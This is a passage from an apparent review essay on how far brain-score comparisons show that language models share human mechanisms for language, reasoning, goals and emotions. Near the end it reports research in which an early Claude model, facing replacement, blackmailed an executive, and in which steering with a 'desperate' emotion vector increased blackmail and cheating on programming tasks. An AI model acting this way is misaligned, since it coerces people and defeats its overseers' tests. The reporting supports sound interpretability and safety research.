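This result avoids several problems with ordinary brain scores. The sentences were unrelated and in random order, so a regression could gain little from knowing a sentence's neighbours. Every sentence had six words, so sentence length could not explain the differences in response. The regression also had to predict responses in people it had not been fitted to, and to sentences whose predicted responses were far outside the range of the originals. Tuckute and colleagues show that GPT-2 XL carries information about what makes the language network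 respond more or less, and that this information generalises across people.

The target was a single number per sentence, however, and fairly simple properties also track it. Sentences that people rated as more common produced a weaker response, with a correlation of −0.41 across the original 1,000. That is about as strong as the regression's 0.38, although the figures aren't directly comparable, because the ratings were compared with responses averaged over ten people. Surprising sentences and ones that are hard to picture also produced stronger responses. Regressions that used only surprisal did substantially worse than GPT-2 XL, so surprisal alone can't explain the result. But a model that combined a few such properties might also have chosen effective sentences without processing language as the brain does.

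In a smaller experiment, the researchers altered random sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. The altered sentences raised the measured response by 57 per cent but did not lower it. Those meant to lower it often looked like lists of words, and the regression had not been fitted to such lists. A model that shares the brain's mechanism should have predicted the response to these too, although the error may come from the regression rather than from GPT-2 XL.

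Tuckute and colleagues describe their method as "causal control" of the language network. They varied the sentences, but did not change anything inside GPT-2 XL to test whether the match depended on it. They also say that the similarity need only hold for representations, not for how the two systems are implemented.

### Taking word length out of a text model

Researchers can learn what a match depends on by removing one kind of information from a model's activations and measuring the match again. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) did this in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* to investigate why language models trained only on text predict activity in the early auditory cortex.

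The data came from six people who had read and listened to the same stories in a scanner. The researchers used three text models, BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5, and two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper. For each scan, they counted the letters and words that the person had just met and measured how much the word lengths varied. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict the model's activations from these features, and subtracted the prediction:

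$$r = W - L\theta$$

Here $W$ contains the activations, $L$ contains a feature such as the number of letters, $\theta$ contains the fitted weights, and $r$ is the residual. Because the encoding model is also linear, removing a feature's linear contribution removes most of what the encoding model could have gained from that feature.

Removing the number of letters alone reduced the match by over 30 per cent. Longer words usually have more sounds as well as more letters, so a model that tracks letters can predict activity in a brain area that tracks sounds. Oota and colleagues conclude that simple features like this account for all of the text models' match with the early auditory cortex. Mariya Toneva, who worked on the study, later wrote in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that the ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished".

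This is a clear case of a match without a shared mechanism. The team could recognise it because neuroscientists already know a lot about the auditory cortex. Toneva warns that similar correlations could easily mislead researchers who study brain areas that are less well understood.

In the areas that process language, by contrast, removing the simple features made little difference to the text models' match, while the speech models lost all of theirs. So the text models' match doesn't come from word length, the number of words or the other features the team removed. It could still come from word meaning or another feature the team didn't remove, and neither would show that the model and the brain take the same steps.

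Subtraction has two further limits. It removes everything that varies linearly with word length, including some information about grammar, since words like "of" and "the" are short. The researchers also subtracted the features from saved activations rather than running the model without them, so the experiment shows what the regression relied on but not whether the model uses word length to process language.

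### Models trained to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed language models to test whether a model that no longer matches the brain also gets worse at language.

Merlin and Toneva used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and brain recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. To each model they added a component that predicts the brain recordings from the model's activations. Training would normally adjust the model to make this component more accurate, but they reversed the training signal where it passed from the component into the model. The component kept learning to predict the recordings, while the model changed in ways that made this harder. They also kept training the model to predict words so that it would not lose that ability.

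For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but with the brain scans in shuffled order. The scans no longer corresponded to the text, so this training had nothing systematic about the brain to remove. The researchers compared a pair of models only if the first matched the brain significantly less well than the second and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words.

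They then tested both on more than 200 language datasets. For each one, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations. One task was to tell "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled", and others covered parts of speech, word meaning and the structure of a text.

The models that no longer matched the brain did worse overall, and the difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio-story data, where the training had removed less of the match. The decline seemed greatest for grammar and meaning, but the differences for particular areas of language were not significant when the researchers averaged over all models and datasets.

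Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need a brain match to remain good at language, but there is a simpler explanation for their result. Suppose a brain area responds differently to nouns and verbs. To stop the added component from predicting this, training has to remove the difference between nouns and verbs from the model's activations. A probe for parts of speech will then do worse. The same thing would happen if the researchers replaced the brain scans with a spreadsheet of a linguist's labels for every word. The model would lose the information in the labels, but this would not show that it had shared a mechanism with the spreadsheet.

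The shuffled scans can't rule this out, because they contain no usable information about the text. A better comparison would be a model trained to be bad at predicting something else that carries linguistic information, such as fixed word lists, with enough noise added to make them as hard to predict as brain scans. If removing the brain information did more damage than this training did, that would suggest that the information in brain recordings is especially important to language models.

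Removing the match with the brain harmed the models' performance on tasks about meaning. It should have done little harm if the match had come entirely from timing or position, so the information that predicts the brain seems to overlap with information that language tasks need. But the altered models could still predict words about as well as the others, at least on the kind of text they were trained on, which suggests that a good brain match isn't necessary for predicting words.

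### Training models on brain recordings

Researchers can also train a model to predict brain recordings better, which Toneva's group calls brain-tuning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Before this training, the models' match with the language areas had come entirely from simple features of the sound and text.

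After brain-tuning, two of the three families of models matched new recordings from the language areas better, and the match depended less on simple features. The models also did better on tests of meaning without getting worse at processing speech. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), tuning on several people at once cut the fMRI data needed by a factor of five, raised the match by up to 50 per cent, and carried over to new datasets.

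Brain-tuning trains a model to match brain recordings, so a better match afterwards is not evidence about whether models and brains arrive at the same solution independently. The better match might not even reflect language, since the model could have learned to predict quirks of the scanner or of blood flow.

New recordings help rule this out, especially if they use a different method. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that models trained on fMRI got better at predicting electrical activity, including in the Podcast recordings. fMRI measures blood flow and electrodes don't, so the models must have learned something that isn't specific to fMRI. It could still be information about the stories that both methods detect, and the result doesn't show how the brain or the model computes it.

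Gains on language tasks are also hard to interpret. Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned text models consistently beat copies trained with shuffled scans. But those copies had been trained to make the component that predicted the scans perform worse, which may have harmed them slightly. Compared with the original models, which had no extra training, the results were mixed. Brain-tuned BERT was significantly better overall when the recordings came from the radio stories, but not when they came from *Harry Potter*. A fair test would give the original model the same amount of extra training on the same text.

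Other groups have extended the idea. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on brain recordings from bilingual people to test whether the benefits extend to more than one language. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* reports inconclusive results from using fMRI data to try to improve moral reasoning.

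Researchers recorded fMRI while people solved deductive reasoning problems, then used the recordings to find directions in a language model's activations that relate to the brain activity. They shifted the activations along these directions while the model was answering, and also used the brain signals in further training. Reasoning improved in ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and these gains came on top of those from training on text alone.

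Better reasoning after such training shows that the recordings can supply a useful signal, but not that the model now reasons as people do. A model could benefit from the signal without learning the process that produced it. The models' match with the brain was weaker within a single type of reasoning than across all the problems together. Part of the overall match may therefore come from telling one type of problem from another, which a model can do without solving them the way people do. If directions taken from shuffled recordings, or from another system's responses to the same problems, improved reasoning as much, the human brain data would not be responsible for the gain.

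*Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models* proposes a larger programme, in which models would learn from brain recordings, particularly from the prefrontal cortex, of people doing progressively harder reasoning tasks. The proposal has no results yet.

### Models as model organisms

Toneva thinks neuroscientists should treat pretrained language models as "model organisms" and stop treating them as finished theories of the brain. To make a traditional computational model, researchers start with a hypothesis and build in the mechanism they want to test. A language model comes already trained, and nobody knows in advance what mechanisms it contains. Biologists likewise have to investigate a mouse or a fruit fly before they can learn anything from it about people. Toneva wants researchers to find the mechanisms inside language models, change those mechanisms, and see what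 happens to the match with the brain.

This claim is more modest than saying that models and brains share a mechanism, and it fits the evidence better. But the comparison with animals leaves out shared ancestry. Biologists can expect a mouse's heart to work much like a human heart because both species inherited it from a common ancestor, which is the kind of background fact that Guest and Martin say an analogy needs. A language model has no such ancestry. It learned from text that people wrote, which is a reason to expect it to share information about language with the brain, but a much weaker reason to expect it to process language the same way.

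Brain-tuning doesn't show that a model shares a mechanism with the brain, because a model can learn to predict brain activity in many ways. It may be more useful as a source of hypotheses. Toneva says that brain-tuned models pick up features of speech that researchers have not yet identified, and suggests identifying them to learn about the auditory cortex. Researchers could then record people listening to speech in which only one of those features changes. If the auditory cortex responded as the brain-tuned model predicted, and models without the feature predicted something else, the brain-tuned model would have passed a harder test of a shared mechanism.

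## What the results say about understanding and reasoning

People use the word "understand" for several abilities, and a brain match is relevant to some of them but not others. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, give the example "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." Someone who understands this sentence may be able to:

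1. Tell what the words mean and how they fit together.
2. Keep track of the situation, such as which piece of wood has the glue on it now.
3. Reason about it, for instance that the man shouldn't wait too long, because glue dries.
4. Connect the word "glue" with the thing it refers to, well enough to find some in a workshop.

A match between a model and the brain is most informative about how the model handles word meaning. Fixed word lists account for much of the match in several datasets, so models and brains probably share some information about what words mean.

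The language network is a poor place to look for the second, because it seems to process only about a sentence at a time. Other brain areas track a story, and language models' activations predict activity in many of them too. But those areas may also respond to topics and characters as they come up, and a regression can detect these from the words alone.

A brain score is almost no help in judging the fourth ability, connecting words to the things they refer to. The regression relates numbers from a model to numbers from a brain, without checking either against real objects. A model that had learned only how "glue" relates to other words could therefore score as well as one that could also recognise glue. People have argued most about the third ability, reasoning.

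### The brain's division of labour

People do most of their reasoning outside the language network, which doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, follow computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Mahowald and colleagues add evidence from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke. Some can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

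If the language network does little while a person does arithmetic, then comparing a model with that network leaves out the brain areas people use to reason. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence for or against human-like thought.

Casto and colleagues go further and argue that the language network achieves only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that it doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. However, its average response could be the same for both even if the detailed pattern of activity differed. For deeper understanding, they think the network has to export information to systems that build mental models of people, objects and places.

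Casto and colleagues' best evidence for this comes from a region near the right temporo-parietal junction, which responds when people think about what others believe. It becomes active when someone reads about a character's beliefs, even if nobody asks a question about them, and when someone watches a silent film that requires the same kind of thinking. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence exists for very few other systems, and that some studies have found no export. Activity in one of these systems wouldn't prove that the person had understood, because people can try to picture a situation and fail.

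Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, object that thought can depend on language even if the two use different brain areas. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people think. Adults with aphasia do worse on some nonverbal reasoning tests, and interfering with people's use of language makes it harder for them to learn rules. Similarly, Lupyan and colleagues argue, a language model's ability to diagnose a patient depends on language even though the model may use different circuits for diagnosis and for making verbs agree with nouns.

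The two sets of findings about aphasia can both be right. A patient who has almost no language but plays chess shows that chess doesn't require an intact language network. Lower scores in a group of patients could mean that language helps with some kinds of reasoning, or that their strokes also damaged neighbouring areas.

Lupyan and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that a system can't learn to think from text. But a model's match with the language network still isn't evidence of reasoning, because even if people need language to develop their reasoning, that network is mostly inactive while they reason.

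### Concepts in sentences, pictures and word clouds

The best evidence that a match between brains and language models can involve more than language comes from Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They looked for brain regions that respond to a concept in the same way however a person encounters it, then tested whether language models predict activity there.

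They used fMRI recordings of 17 people from another experiment by the team behind Pereira2018. It covered 180 concepts, such as "bird", "seafood" and "willingly". In separate sessions, each person saw the concept word in a sentence, next to a picture, and in a cloud of related words. A voxel is consistent if the concepts that produce a strong response in one format also do so in the other two. For each voxel, the researchers listed its average response to every concept in each format, and calculated

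$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[r(S,P) + r(S,W) + r(W,P)\right]$$

where $S$, $P$ and $W$ are the lists for sentences, pictures and word clouds, and $r$ is the correlation between two lists. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats, and is similarly stable for the other concepts, has a high $C$.

The 15 models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters, and some could also process images. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the models predicted activity better in areas where consistent voxels were more common. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models that process images also predicted activity in visual areas that respond to the image rather than the concept.

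The match extends beyond the brain's language areas. In one region involved in vision, on the underside of the brain, the models' scores rose with a voxel's consistency (0.33) but were unrelated to how selectively it responded to language (0.01). The division-of-labour argument is therefore not grounds for dismissing this match as a resemblance to the language network. Even models trained only on text seem to carry information about concepts that the brain also holds outside that network.

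However, participants saw the concept word in every format, including beside the picture, and were told to think about its meaning. A voxel could therefore respond consistently because the person had read the same word each time. Showing the pictures without the word would better test whether the voxel responds to the concept itself.

Consistent voxels are also likely to give less noisy recordings, which are easier to predict, but the overall trend remained when Ryskina and colleagues adjusted for the noise ceiling. A further problem is that each concept had several sentences, so a regression may have been trained on some of them and tested on others. That can't explain the word-cloud result, because the researchers averaged the responses to each concept's word clouds into one.

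The study supports a claim about the first kind of understanding, in a form that isn't tied to language, but offers much less support for claims about the others. RSA also showed a match in all 15 models, but larger models had no clear advantage, even though they are generally much better at using what they have learned.

### Centaur and the two-step task

Centaur, the model of human behaviour whose digit memory is superhuman, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this training also made its activations better at predicting human brain activity, although the training used no brain data.

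*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the tasks behind that claim, the two-step task. A player chooses between two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. The player then chooses between two aliens on the planet, who may have treasure. Suppose an unusual flight leads to treasure. A player who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again. One who thinks about how the rockets behave will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet. People use a mix of both strategies.

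Da Pelo and colleagues gave the task to five general-purpose models with no training on the choices in Centaur's dataset. The models could look up information about the task's rewards. The scores below measure how badly each system predicted people's choices, so lower is better:

| System | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
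| A standard cognitive model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's training | 0.63 |
| Guessing at random | 0.69 |

The general-purpose models came close to Centaur, but the comparison is rough because Da Pelo and colleagues used a different method from Centaur's developers to estimate the models' probabilities. The result also depended heavily on the reward information. When the researchers removed the current trial's reward from what the models could look up, the error rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, close to the error expected from guessing.

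For the brain comparison, Da Pelo and colleagues asked three of the models to write down a predicted level of activity for 14 brain regions at each choice. These predictions had average correlations with human recordings of between 0.86 and 0.93, while the highest correlation reported for Centaur was about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues say that the figures aren't comparable with Centaur's, so they don't show that the other models match the brain better. Centaur's developers predicted brain activity from its internal activations, whereas these models wrote out numbers after seeing an example of a human activity profile. Some regions may be more active than others on nearly every trial, so a model could get a high correlation by copying the example.

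The experiment shows that a high correlation across brain regions can be easy to get, but it doesn't show that Centaur's score arose the same way. Scoring the example profile alone would show how much of the other models' success came from copying.

A simpler reason to doubt that Centaur's improved match reflects human-like thinking is that Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and their brain activity during the task partly reflects those choices. The match could therefore improve even if Centaur doesn't predict choices the way people make them.

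Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur is built too differently from a person to count as a theory of how people do the task. It has the whole history of the game in its prompt, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory, and its parameters don't change as it plays. The memory difference is a real problem. The fixed parameters are weaker evidence, because a language model can adjust to feedback through its activations as the prompt grows. We would have to examine Centaur's internals to find out whether it does this the way people do.

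### Reasoning tokens and response times

A similar dispute concerns how long people and models take to reason. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens in these steps with the time people spent on the same problems.

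MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the results for seven types of problem. Within each type, the problems that took people longer tended to take models more tokens. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and visual puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another took the most. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's time and the model's tokens averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 between types, although the second figure comes from only seven averages. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to problems in which the solver must find the best explanation of some evidence.

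Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal, *PNAS*, with *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They argued that if the tokens reflected human-like reasoning, changing their number should change how well the model does. When they varied the length of the reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and in one condition removed it, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models learn to write more about hard problems because their training data pair such problems with longer worked solutions.

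De Varda and colleagues replied that the written steps are linked to accuracy and reflect the main sources of a problem's complexity. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that De Varda's group also said very easy problems all need close to a minimum number of tokens, which would explain why a model writes so much about a trivial sum. When replying to this and other criticisms, the group defended the correlation as a fact that needs explaining and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

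Hu and Wang then ran their own test on two gpt-oss models. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, at three settings of reasoning effort. The models used more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence against the suggestion that the number of tokens doesn't depend on how hard a sum is.

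The test is less useful for deciding whether the tokens matter to the answer, because the effort setting barely changed how many tokens the models produced. This also weakens part of Vankov and colleagues' criticism, since a setting that hardly changes the reasoning can't be expected to change accuracy much. Their condition with no written reasoning is more informative, because it shows that the model often didn't need the steps for these tasks, much as an adult can write out the working for a simple sum without needing to.

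Hu and Wang also cite evidence that models don't merely copy the length of worked solutions. Smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written steps still produced long reasoning, but the correlation between its length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If copying were enough to produce the correlation, it should have fallen less.

Other evidence suggests that people and models spend their effort differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the data from the coloured-grid puzzles. Models tended to use more tokens on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failures, while models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early, whereas the models carried on, with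 more phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider". Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison for models is between those that solved a puzzle and those that didn't. The pattern was less clear for problems about relations between things.

A model's written steps may not accurately record its reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had little effect on models' answers to maths questions. De Varda told MIT News that the steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suggested that the real computation probably happens in the activations.

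A problem that needs more steps will take almost any solver longer, whatever those steps are. The correlation is good evidence that people and reasoning models find many of the same problems hard, but weak evidence that they solve them in the same way. De Varda comes close to accepting this in the replies.

### The gap between GPT-2 and current systems

Many brain comparisons use models such as GPT-2 XL, which are much weaker than current ones. Even the largest models that Ryskina and colleagues tested are small by current standards. To fit an encoding model, researchers need the AI model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for their best systems. Using GPT-2 again also makes it easier to compare a new study with older ones.

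Casto and colleagues treat early models like GPT-2 as the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding, which makes them useful for studying what the brain's language network might do on its own. But if GPT-2 matches the brain and reasons badly, we learn very little from that about whether a current system can reason.

Researchers can't assume that models that reason better will have higher brain scores, because the match with the brain's language network levels off early in training while reasoning continues to improve.

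The evidence that current systems reason comes from what they can do. Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on both the division-of-labour argument and the study of reasoning tokens, told MIT News that until recently she had thought neural networks that could reason were a long way off. She described the change in terms of models getting better at maths problems and writing code, not brain recordings.

AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that were previously open. They can't have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them. Mathematicians or proof-checking programs can verify every step without knowing anything about a model's activations. This is strong evidence that the systems reason, though not that they reason the way people do. If one of them had a low brain score, its proofs would still be valid, and the score might only mean that it had found them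 differently from how a person would.

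## What the results say about goals, feelings and consciousness

In most studies that compare brains with AI models, people lie in a scanner and read, listen or look at pictures, and they rarely have to choose anything. A goal is a disposition to bring about some outcomes rather than others, so evidence of a goal comes from what a system chooses and how its choices change when someone changes the situation. Recordings of people following a story therefore contain very little evidence about goals.

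### Two robots with opposite goals

Suppose two robots see a glass near the edge of a table. They have the same world model, meaning that they make the same predictions about what each action would lead to. The first robot gets a reward of 1 if the glass survives and −1 if it breaks, and the second gets the reverse. Each picks the action $a$ with the highest expected reward,

$$Q(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s')$$

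where $s$ is the present scene, $s'$ is a possible outcome, $P$ is the world model and $R$ is the reward.

| Action | Chance that the glass breaks | Expected reward, first robot | Expected reward, second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the glass | 90% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it alone | 5% | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Two robots can represent a scene with a glass on a table using exactly the same activations, even if one leaves the glass alone and the other pushes it off. Any brain score computed from those activations will then be the same for both.

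Including the activations that carry the expected rewards wouldn't help. The second robot's values are the first robot's with the signs reversed, so a regression can match them by reversing the sign of a weight. The linear CKA score also stays the same, because linear CKA ignores reflections.

In real systems, goals can affect what is represented. A robot that plans many steps ahead will consider different futures depending on its goal, and training for a goal tends to improve the representation of whatever matters to that goal. A robot with no use for glasses might barely represent them, so a comparison could reveal that a system tracks glasses. But this would not show whether the system aims to protect glasses or break them, because both goals require tracking them.

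### Instruction tuning

A language model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good responses, after which it usually answers. This is a large change in behavior, so comparing brain scores before and after tuning gives a rough test of whether the scores are sensitive to such dispositions.

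*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 pretrained models with 17 tuned versions, using three sets of fMRI recordings. Tuning raised the brain score by a relative 6.2 per cent on average, so a score of 0.30 would become about 0.32. Scores for some of the larger models barely changed, and tuning did not generally improve the match with people's reading times.

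To find out what caused the increase, Aw and colleagues tuned one model on the same examples with the instructions removed. Its score also rose, though less than with the instructions, so part of the gain came from the extra text. Across models, brain scores correlated with world knowledge at 0.81 and with the logarithm of model size at 0.95. Larger models generally know more, so the effects of knowledge and size are hard to separate, but neither is a goal. Two of the study's three datasets were Pereira2018 and Blank2014. On those two, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* traced most of GPT-2 XL's score to simple features.

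Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, found no benefit from tuning. They used recordings of 50 people who read five science articles at their own pace. Instead of a model's activations, they used its attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a given word. Before the comparison, they removed patterns that all the models share, such as attending to the previous word. The scores below are correlations normalised by a ceiling. Alpaca and Vicuna are tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA:

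| Size | LLaMA | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.583 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
| 65 billion parameters | 0.624 | – | – |

Model size affected the scores, but tuned and untuned models of the same size scored almost the same. When the researchers kept the shared patterns in, the effect of size was much weaker, and tuning still made almost no difference.

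The results for other recordings were less uniform. Gao and colleagues also analysed recordings of 26 people listening to a Chinese audiobook and report no difference between tuned and untuned models, but the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* lists scores of 0.199 for the largest untuned model and 0.174 for its tuned version. When the same people answered questions about the story, the untuned model did better at the smaller size and the tuned one at the larger size. In the commentary *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) concludes that instruction tuning makes models more useful but does not seem to bring them closer to human cognition.

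A check by Gao and colleagues helps explain why tuning made so little difference. On plain sentences, most tuned models had nearly the same attention weights as the models they came from. When the researchers added "Please translate this sentence into German:" before the sentences, attention shifted more in the tuned models. The readers in the scanner received no such instructions, so the recordings don't cover the situations in which tuning matters most. Gao and colleagues say tuned models might fit recordings of people following instructions better, but suitable public recordings are lacking.

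AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model's match with the brain's language network peaks early in pretraining. Its brain score could therefore be close to its highest before the model has acquired most of the dispositions that users will encounter.

None of these studies directly compared models with opposite goals. Researchers could do so by tuning two copies of a model on the same situations, rewarding one for helping people and the other for harming them. If the argument about the robots is right, the copies could have very similar brain scores and still behave in opposite ways.

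### People who make decisions in the scanner

Recordings of people making decisions should be more informative. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares reasoning models with fMRI recordings of people playing games, and finds that models that play more like people also tend to predict the players' brain activity better. The correlations are about 0.04 in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, similar to those in earlier work with podcast stories.

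The match between model and brain was strongest in visual areas. A model that detects the same things on the screen as a person will probably make some of the same moves. The link between human-like play and brain match may therefore come from how the model and the person represent the game, and it doesn't show that they want the same outcome.

A match in brain areas that respond to reward, such as the ventral striatum, would be more relevant because it could show that a model carries information about what people find rewarding. But a model needs that information to predict what people will do, whether or not it pursues the same things. To find out what the model pursues, researchers would have to change the rewards for its choices and see whether its choices change accordingly.

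### Social and emotional content

In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for what a language model doesn't capture about brain responses to language. They used MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* and of one person listening to personal stories from The Moth, a storytelling organisation. They predicted the brain signal for each word from GPT-2 XL's activations, tested the predictions on continuous stretches of held-out text, and ranked the sentences by prediction error.

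They then gave GPT-3 samples from the 100 worst-predicted and 100 well-predicted sentences and asked how the two sets differed. A second language model checked GPT-3's suggestions against other sentences. For *Harry Potter*, the leading suggestions included emotional intensity, conflict between characters and body language. Characters interacting with their surroundings also made the top ten. Zhou and colleagues grouped these into two gaps, one in social and emotional knowledge and one in physical common sense.

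The evidence for the grouping is modest. The second-highest suggestion was complex grammar, which belongs to neither group, and only one of the top ten suggestions for the Moth stories was statistically significant. Emotional passages may also produce larger brain responses, which allow larger errors regardless of what the model represents.

A further experiment gives better support. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on about 33,000 questions about people's feelings and social situations, such as how someone would feel after bursting into tears at work. The retrained model predicted brain activity better than the original at most sensors between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. For part of that period, it improved more on words that raters had marked as social. Training on questions about everyday physical tasks similarly helped most with physical words. The gains did not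 come from better word prediction in general.

A simple explanation for the original gap is that GPT-2 XL lacked some information about how people feel and react, and the multiple-choice questions provided it. The gap isn't a sign that GPT-2 XL has no feelings, because we would then have to say that the questions had started to give it feelings.

In *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied social concepts with RSA. Thirty people heard definitions of 36 personality traits, such as "cruel", "loyal" and "envious", and imagined someone behaving that way. A classifier could use fMRI recordings from many parts of the brain to tell desirable traits from undesirable ones, and emotional traits from others. These parts included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and other areas that people use when they imagine social situations. GPT-2's representations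 of the definitions matched brain activity in fewer areas, in the upper and front parts of both temporal lobes.

The researchers take this to mean that people process the language of a definition and also simulate the experience it describes. The two maps can only be compared roughly, because a classifier trained to make one distinction may detect weaker signals than RSA does. A match would also be weak evidence about feeling, because someone doing the task can imagine an envious person without being envious. Even the human recordings therefore don't separate knowing about an emotion from having it.

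### Emotion concepts inside a model

A doctor can recognise that a patient is frightened, predict what the patient will do and choose calming words without feeling afraid. Similarly, a language model needs information about emotions to predict what people write. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that finding this information in a model's activations doesn't show that the information affects what the model writes.

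In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave one direction in the model's activations per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

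The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though the rest of the message stays the same. The main direction in which the vectors differ also correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this correlation surprising, and expect simple word representations to show something similar.

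To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They then had the model choose again while they added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

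Steering may partly change how the model interprets an activity. The added vectors were also half as large as typical activations, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary use. But the experiment changes something inside the model and measures the choices that follow, which a brain score doesn't do.

Steering also affected more serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes tests in which the model learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of cases. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails. Adding "desperate" also led to more cheating on programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly,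 sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that these do not imply subjective experience. They found that, unlike human moods, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, so while the model writes a story they follow the character's emotions. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant but did not find one, although the model could retrieve earlier emotions through attention when needed.

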